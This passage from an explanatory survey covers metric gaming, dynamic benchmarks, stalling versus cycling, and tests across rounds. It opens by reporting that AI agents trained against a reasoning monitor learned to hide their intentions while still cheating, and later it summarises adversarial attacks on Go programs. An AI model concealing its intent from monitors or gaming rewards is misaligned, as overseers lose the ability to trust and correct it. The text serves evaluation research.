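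In the survey's clearest example, Baker and colleagues monitored the written reasoning of AI agents, which caught more cheating than monitoring their actions alone. But when training rewarded agents for passing the monitor, some learned to hide their intentions while still cheating. The monitor's scores then looked better even though the behaviour hadn't improved.

In the minimax model, such a contest may have reached an equilibrium among the metrics the designer has considered. The duality gap would then be close to zero, but only because it is measured over those metrics alone. Another round of retraining would help only if the new labels came from a judge without the same blind spot. Wolf and colleagues had such a judge in the gold model. A developer who uses another AI model to label the data may pass on that model's blind spots instead, as Wang and colleagues note.

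### Dynamic benchmarks

In a *dynamic benchmark*, annotators look for examples that the latest model gets wrong and add them to the benchmark, and developers then train a new model on the expanded set. Unlike the metric designer and optimizer, annotators and developers both want a better model, so any failure to improve comes from the procedure and not from gaming.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses this procedure under generous assumptions. Annotators find every mistake the latest model makes in the population of interest. The next benchmark then mixes the original data with the mistakes of all earlier models, giving each set equal weight. Developers always produce a model with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the current benchmark. The final result is a majority vote of all the models.

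If $\varepsilon$ is zero, three rounds are enough to make the vote always right. Each new model avoids all the earlier models' mistakes, so no two models fail on the same example.

If $\varepsilon$ is small but positive, three rounds still help a lot. Suppose that the original data represent the population well. The first model then has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The second must do well on a benchmark in which the original data and the first model's mistakes each have half the weight, so its error on either part is at most $2\varepsilon$. For the third model, the limit on each part is $3\varepsilon$. The vote fails only where at least two models fail together, so its error is at most

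$$\varepsilon\cdot 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon\cdot 3\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon\cdot 3\varepsilon = 11\varepsilon^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this is 0.11%.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

More rounds may bring no further improvement of this kind. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data sets and votes, the vote's error can be at least $\varepsilon^2/8$. Their proof uses models that repeat a small set of mistakes and add different ones each time.

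For example, take a population of 100,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 10\%$. Every model fails on the same 250 core examples and on 4,750 others that no other model gets wrong, so it fails on 5% of the original data. The core also makes up 5% of every earlier model's mistakes, so the model's error is 5% on every part of the benchmark, within the 10% allowance. This can continue for 21 rounds before the models run out of new examples to fail on. Annotators report the core every time, but it never makes up more than 5% of the benchmark, and the vote always gets the core examples wrong.

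The benchmark has the necessary information but doesn't give enough weight to repeated mistakes. Suppose the maintainer instead doubles an example's weight each time a model gets it wrong. After six rounds, the core makes up about 11% of the total weight, so the next model can't get all of it wrong without exceeding its allowance.

This doubling is a form of multiplicative weights, and the regret theorem explains why it helps. We can treat the weighting of examples as one player's mixed strategy and the weighting of models as the other's. Whatever weights the examples have, developers can find a model with error at most $\varepsilon$. The minimax theorem then implies that the models can be weighted so that, on each example, the models that are wrong hold at most $\varepsilon$ of the total weight. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, a vote with those weights is right on every example. An equilibrium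 therefore exists, and the stall occurs because the revision rule fails to find it.

Shirali and colleagues consider a related method based on AdaBoost, an algorithm that reweights examples and combines models. After $t$ rounds its error is at most

$$e^{-(1-2\varepsilon)^2t/2},$$

which is below 0.001% after 40 rounds if $\varepsilon = 10\%$. But they consider it impractical for a live benchmark because the maintainer has to reweight the whole population and draw samples from it. A fixed archive of examples would be easier to reweight, though it would support conclusions only about the archive.

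Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 4% of a population has random yes-or-no labels. Any model gets about half of these wrong, which is 2% of the population. If the model makes real mistakes on another 1%, two thirds of the examples that annotators add are noise. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of random labels is larger than $\varepsilon$, examples with random labels can make up a substantial part of the benchmark. Developers then work on examples that no model can reliably get right, and may neglect the real mistakes.

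### What the hierarchical design adds

Shirali and colleagues also propose a benchmark with two layers. The maintainer runs three ordinary rounds and treats the vote of those three models as a single model. Annotators look for the vote's mistakes, and the maintainer adds them to the benchmark and runs three more rounds. After a third group of three rounds, the final answer is a vote of the three votes.

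This design focuses annotators on mistakes that remain after a vote, such as the core in the example above. Its error is at most of order $\varepsilon^3$ if the original data represent the population well. Shirali and colleagues prove that it can't guarantee an error below $\varepsilon^3/2$. They had hoped for $\varepsilon^4$, which it would reach if the second layer squared the error of the first.

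The extra accuracy requires nine rounds of model building in sequence instead of three. Running the three groups in parallel wouldn't help, because annotators might find the same mistakes in each. A third layer would need 27 rounds. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of no study of a dynamic benchmark with more than 20.

### Stalling in simulation

The proof shows only that bad sequences exist, so Shirali and colleagues simulated ordinary dynamic benchmarks to see whether such sequences are common. They used CIFAR-10 and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs that models classify by whether one sentence follows from the other. They kept only examples that a small initial model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. They repeated the procedure 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with different random starts.

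The vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, sequences that started well tended to stay better than the others, so extra rounds didn't fix the bad ones.

To test whether the mechanism in the proof was responsible, the researchers measured how often the vote was also wrong on examples that two models both got wrong. On CIFAR-10, this overlap at round 4 correlated at 0.46 with the vote's error at round 25, while the vote's own error at round 4 correlated at only 0.18, which wasn't statistically significant. On SNLI, the overlap at round 6 correlated at 0.68 with the final error. Shared mistakes thus gave an earlier warning of a stall than the current score did. The models had at most about 120,000 trainable parameters, and much larger models may share fewer or different mistakes.

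### How stalling differs from cycling

In both stalling and cycling, the designer keeps revising the metric without reaching the goal. They have different causes and need different remedies.

| | Cycling in a zero-sum game | Stalling in a dynamic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Each side responds to the other's latest strategy | New models can repeat a few mistakes and still meet the target |
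| Latest strategy | Returns close to earlier ones | Keeps changing, but the core mistakes remain |
| Average or vote | Approaches equilibrium if both sides have low regret | Stops improving |
| What can help | Averaging, damping or optimism | More weight on repeated mistakes, a smaller $\varepsilon$ or a second layer |

Cycles and stalls differ most clearly in the effect of averaging. In a cycle, the strategies err in opposite directions at different times, so averaging them can cancel the errors. In a stall, all the models make the same core mistakes, so a vote among them repeats those mistakes. Smaller or better-timed revisions don't help with a stall either, because nothing is overshooting.

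In the same contest, models might repeat some mistakes while their other mistakes cycle. The majority vote would then remove the cycling mistakes and leave the repeated ones, and the maintainer might take the improvement as a sign that more rounds will remove the repeated ones too.

Wolf and colleagues also saw gains flatten after about three rounds, but the resemblance to the theorem is probably a coincidence. They measured policies trained against a reward model, whereas the theorem concerns a vote among classifiers. Their curves may have flattened because the reward model was approaching the gold standard or because it was too small to get any closer. The better results with 160 million parameters suggest that size was at least partly responsible.

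## Telling a cycle from progress in the record

Cycling, stalling and progress can look alike within any single round, because in each case the designer fixes the latest problem and the next round brings another. To tell them apart, the designer needs to know how well old exploits work against new metrics, but an ordinary record shows only how well each exploit worked against the metric of its own round.

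### The cross-round test

The missing results come from testing saved versions against each other.

1. Save a working copy of every metric and every optimizer at the end of each round. For a metric, this includes the scoring code and any model it uses as a judge. If the optimizer is a person or a firm, save its submissions.
2. Test every optimizer against every metric several times, and audit some of the results to separate gaming from good work.
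3. Put the average gaming gains in a table, with optimizers as rows and metrics as columns, both in order of date.
4. Read each row to the right of the diagonal, which shows what an exploit earns against later metrics. Then read the diagonal, which shows what each optimizer earned in its own round.

In the two-metric example, suppose the designer answers the latest exploit and the optimizer moves second. Four rounds give this table.

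| Cycle | Metric 1 (A) | Metric 2 (B) | Metric 3 (A) | Metric 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Exploit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exploit 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Exploit 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Exploit 1 stops working in round 2 and works again in round 3. In the next table, whose numbers are invented, the designer makes steady progress. Exploits never work again once a revision has closed them, and each new exploit earns less than the one before.

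| Progress | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Metric 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploit 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last table, also invented, shows a stall. Every exploit combines a new trick worth 1 with a core flaw worth 1. Each revision closes the latest trick but leaves the flaw.

| Stall | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Metric 4 |
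|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exploit 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Old exploits now lose half their value and then level off.

### Splitting ranking from circling

Larger tables are hard to read by eye. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split tables of AI agents against tasks, which have the same shape as a table of optimizers against metrics. Let $S_{ij}$ be the gain of exploit $i$ against metric $j$, $r_i$ the average of row $i$, $c_j$ the average of column $j$, and $m$ the overall average. The part that averages can't explain is

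$$\tilde S_{ij} = S_{ij} - r_i - c_j + m.$$

In the cycle table, this remainder is 1 wherever the exploit fits the metric and −1 elsewhere. It accounts for two thirds of the variation, measured by squared differences from the overall average.

But a large remainder doesn't prove that there is a cycle. In the progress table, the remainder accounts for 52% of the variation, although no exploit ever returns. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) similarly points out that a game can be *transitive*, meaning that stronger players consistently beat weaker ones, even if the results don't equal the differences between the players' ratings. The remainder also may not reflect the cause of a stall, since a flaw that adds 1 to every cell raises only the overall average.

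A clearer test compares whole versions with each other. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any game in which both players choose from the same options splits into a ranking and a cyclic part. If $\phi(v,w)$ is the margin by which $v$ beats $w$, then

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + \psi(v,w),$$

where the rating $f(v)$ is the average margin of $v$ against all versions, and the cyclic part $\psi$ averages zero for each version. They leave GANs out because a discriminator can't play the generator's role. A metric can't play the optimizer's role either, but we can treat a metric and an exploit as a single version and let it play both roles. The margin is then what $v$'s exploit earns against $w$'s metric, minus what $w$'s exploit earns against $v$'s metric.

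If we also count the moment after each revision, before the optimizer has adapted, the two-metric contest passes through four versions:

1. Metric A and the exploit for A
2. Metric B and the exploit for A
3. Metric B and the exploit for B
4. Metric A and the exploit for B

Their ratings are 0, 1, 0 and −1. Version 2 has the highest rating because it combines the less exploitable metric with the exploit that gains more.

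| Comparison | Margin | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 against 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 against 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 against 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 against 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 against 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Versions 2, 3 and 4 each beat the one before, and version 1 beats version 4. Once we remove the effect of the ratings, all four wins have the same margin.

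The same calculation on the progress table assigns 37% of the variation to the cyclic part, although every version beats all earlier ones. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) introduced *Nash clustering*, which avoids this problem. The method finds the equilibrium mix among all versions, puts the versions in that mix into the first cluster, removes them, and repeats with the rest. If there are several equilibrium mixes, it uses the most evenly spread one. The order of the clusters gives the ranking, and their sizes show how much circling there is at each level. The four versions of the two-metric contest form one cluster, while the four rounds of the progress table each form their own.

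Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to nine real games, including Go on a small board and StarCraft II, typically sampling about 1,000 players from each. The clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top, giving the games the shape of a spinning top. They then simulated learning with pools of different sizes, at each step replacing the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the pool on average. Training with small pools cycled in every game. Above a critical pool size, which varied between games, training almost always reached the best players.

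If a metric contest has the same shape, it may cycle in early rounds and settle later. But people play these games for enjoyment, and a metric contest may be more like Blotto, a game about dividing resources. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing with strength, so stronger players had to mix more strategies.

### Use in model evaluation

Evaluators of AI models often use Elo ratings, which give each model one number and predict the winner of a matchup from the difference between the two models' numbers. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) mentions their use in Chatbot Arena, a ranking of language models. Elo can't represent a cycle. For example, rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, even though each beats one of the others.

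Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) analysed such a cycle, which earlier research had found among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat one with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. A version of Elo with two more numbers per program, which represent the cyclic part, predicted all three winners correctly.

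Average ratings also depend on which opponents are in the record. A program's Elo rating rises if someone adds copies of an opponent it beats, so eight nearly identical revisions of a metric would distort a cross-round table in the same way. *Nash averaging*, from the same paper, weights opponents by an equilibrium mix, so adding copies doesn't change the ratings. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may base ratings on only a few tasks even when plenty of other data is available, and that it gives evaluators no way to weight important tasks more heavily.

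*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the split to preferences used in language model alignment and proves that it is unique if the average covers a fixed population. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the split into a statistical rating model. *The Network HHD* (Strang, 2020) shows that competition becomes more transitive and less cyclic as A's performance against B becomes more correlated with its performance against C. By analogy, a designer should expect little circling if an exploit's success against one metric strongly predicts its success against others.

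### Signals that can mislead

The current score is the easiest signal to track, but it shows only the diagonal of the table. A slow cycle can produce a plateau on the diagonal, although Quick and colleagues suggest that a plateau there indicates convergence. On the small gradient orbit computed earlier, the gaming gain stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 for the entire turn.

The size of the change between rounds is no more reliable. The players' strategies on that orbit move by about 0.01 per round forever. The changes can also shrink without the players getting closer to equilibrium, either because they take smaller steps or because their pool is growing. Kumar and colleagues point out that each new champion affects the training objective less as the number of old champions rises.

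Rows of the cross-round table are a better guide to whether there is a cycle than a return to earlier parameters, because two networks can have different parameters and behave identically. Exploits 1 and 3 in the cycle table have identical rows, so these four metrics don't distinguish them, though a fifth might.

The table also gives an estimate of the duality gap. For round $t$, the estimate is

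$$\max_i S_{it} - \min_j S_{tj},$$

the best result of any saved exploit against metric $t$, minus the worst result of exploit $t$ against any saved metric. In the cycle table this is 3 or 1, the true gap in each case. After only one round, though, the table has one exploit and one metric, and the estimate is 0. It is also 0 in round 4 of the progress table. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can never exceed the true gap, since new options can only raise the first term and lower the second.

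Finding the rest of the gap requires a search for new best responses, which can take a lot of computation. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) proposed the gap as a measure of training progress, but *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. An approximate search can also fail when gradients vanish, though *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) reports that perturbing the networks before the search helps.

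Another approach is to train an opponent to find weaknesses. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues found that this gave the exact answer in small games. In a large game, their opponent learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent. *ApproxED* (2023) trains models of the players' best responses and uses them to reduce the estimated gap. In all these methods, a weak search gives a low estimate, so the designer should use the same search budget in every round. Even then, a falling estimate may only mean that weaknesses have become harder to find.

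### Noise, moving targets and new exploits

Noise can make an old exploit seem to work again when it doesn't. Ten rounds produce 45 tests of old exploits against later metrics. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two will wrongly show an exploit returning. The designer can check any apparent return with fresh tests. Quick and colleagues report a standard error for each cell of their table, based on five wind conditions, but this covers only variation in testing. Measuring variation between training runs requires repeating the whole contest.

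Slow cycles are especially hard to detect in noisy data. If an optimizer on the small orbit games A 35% of the time, its expected gain against the designer's successive mixes ranges only from 0.71 to 0.79. If every test uses a random draw from the mixes, it takes about 890 tests per cell for that difference to reach two standard errors. Testing the underlying metrics and exploits separately, then weighting the results by the mixes, requires much less testing.

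With a moving target, the work that the designer wants to reward changes, or the conditions around the contest do. Old exploits may then return for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. Three checks help:

- Retest exploit 1 against the saved copy of metric 1. If the result has changed, something outside the two versions has changed too.
- Compare each version with a yardstick outside the contest.
- Freeze the metric for a few rounds. A cycle between the players should stop as the optimizer settles on its best exploit, whereas changes from outside will continue.

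Quick and colleagues' wind-farm experiment shows why it helps to test against a fixed opponent from outside training. Their adversaries usually beat the controllers they had trained against. But in two of the three training methods, later adversaries did less damage to a fixed expert controller than the first adversary had done, so they hadn't simply become stronger. Each version also has to be tested separately. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, programs that had each evolved against a single opponent could together defeat or match 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28%.

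A set of exploits can also keep growing, so that old exploits no longer work but new ones work just as well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues found this in Go (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Over nine rounds, they trained the program KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved program. Given enough search per move, each program usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. Yet a new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the final program's compute, beat that program in 81% of games at a moderate search setting.

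The adversaries from all nine rounds used variants of one "cyclic attack", named after a ring of stones on the board. If we count each variant as a separate exploit, the record shows new exploits replacing old ones. Grouped together, the variants are one exploit that still works after every revision, so the contest looks stalled. Grouping them is more useful here because it points to a weakness that the revisions never fixed.

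A saved exploit that fails against a new metric can also become effective again with further optimization. In a separate experiment, an adversary's win rate fell to 0% against a defended version of KataGo, then recovered to 92% after further training that used only 8% as much computing power as the defence. Before ruling out an old exploit, the designer should let the optimizer adapt it to the new metric and test it again.

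### How many rounds each judgement needs

Simple counting gives a minimum for each judgement, assuming that the tests are accurate. Noisy contests need more.

| Judgement | Fewest rounds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An old exploit has returned | 3 | It must work, fail and work again |
| Play repeats every $k$ rounds | $2k+1$ | A single return could be a coincidence |
| Revisions may have stalled | 3 | An exploit must survive two later revisions |
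| New exploits may be replacing old ones | 3 | Two must stay dead while a third works |
| Old exploits will stay dead | No number is enough | The next return may lie beyond the record |

The back-and-forth contest needs five rounds to show two returns, while the gradient orbit of about 63 rounds needs 127. A record of $T$ rounds can reveal only cycles shorter than $T$. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) similarly note that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that observers have seen only in part. For example, someone who has seen paper beat rock, but has never seen scissors, would call the change from rock to paper progress.

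A record in which no old exploit returns still puts an upper bound on how often exploits return. Suppose none returns in ten rounds. Metrics 3 to 10 each had a chance to revive one. If we treat these eight revisions as independent, the chance that any given revision revives an old exploit could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.
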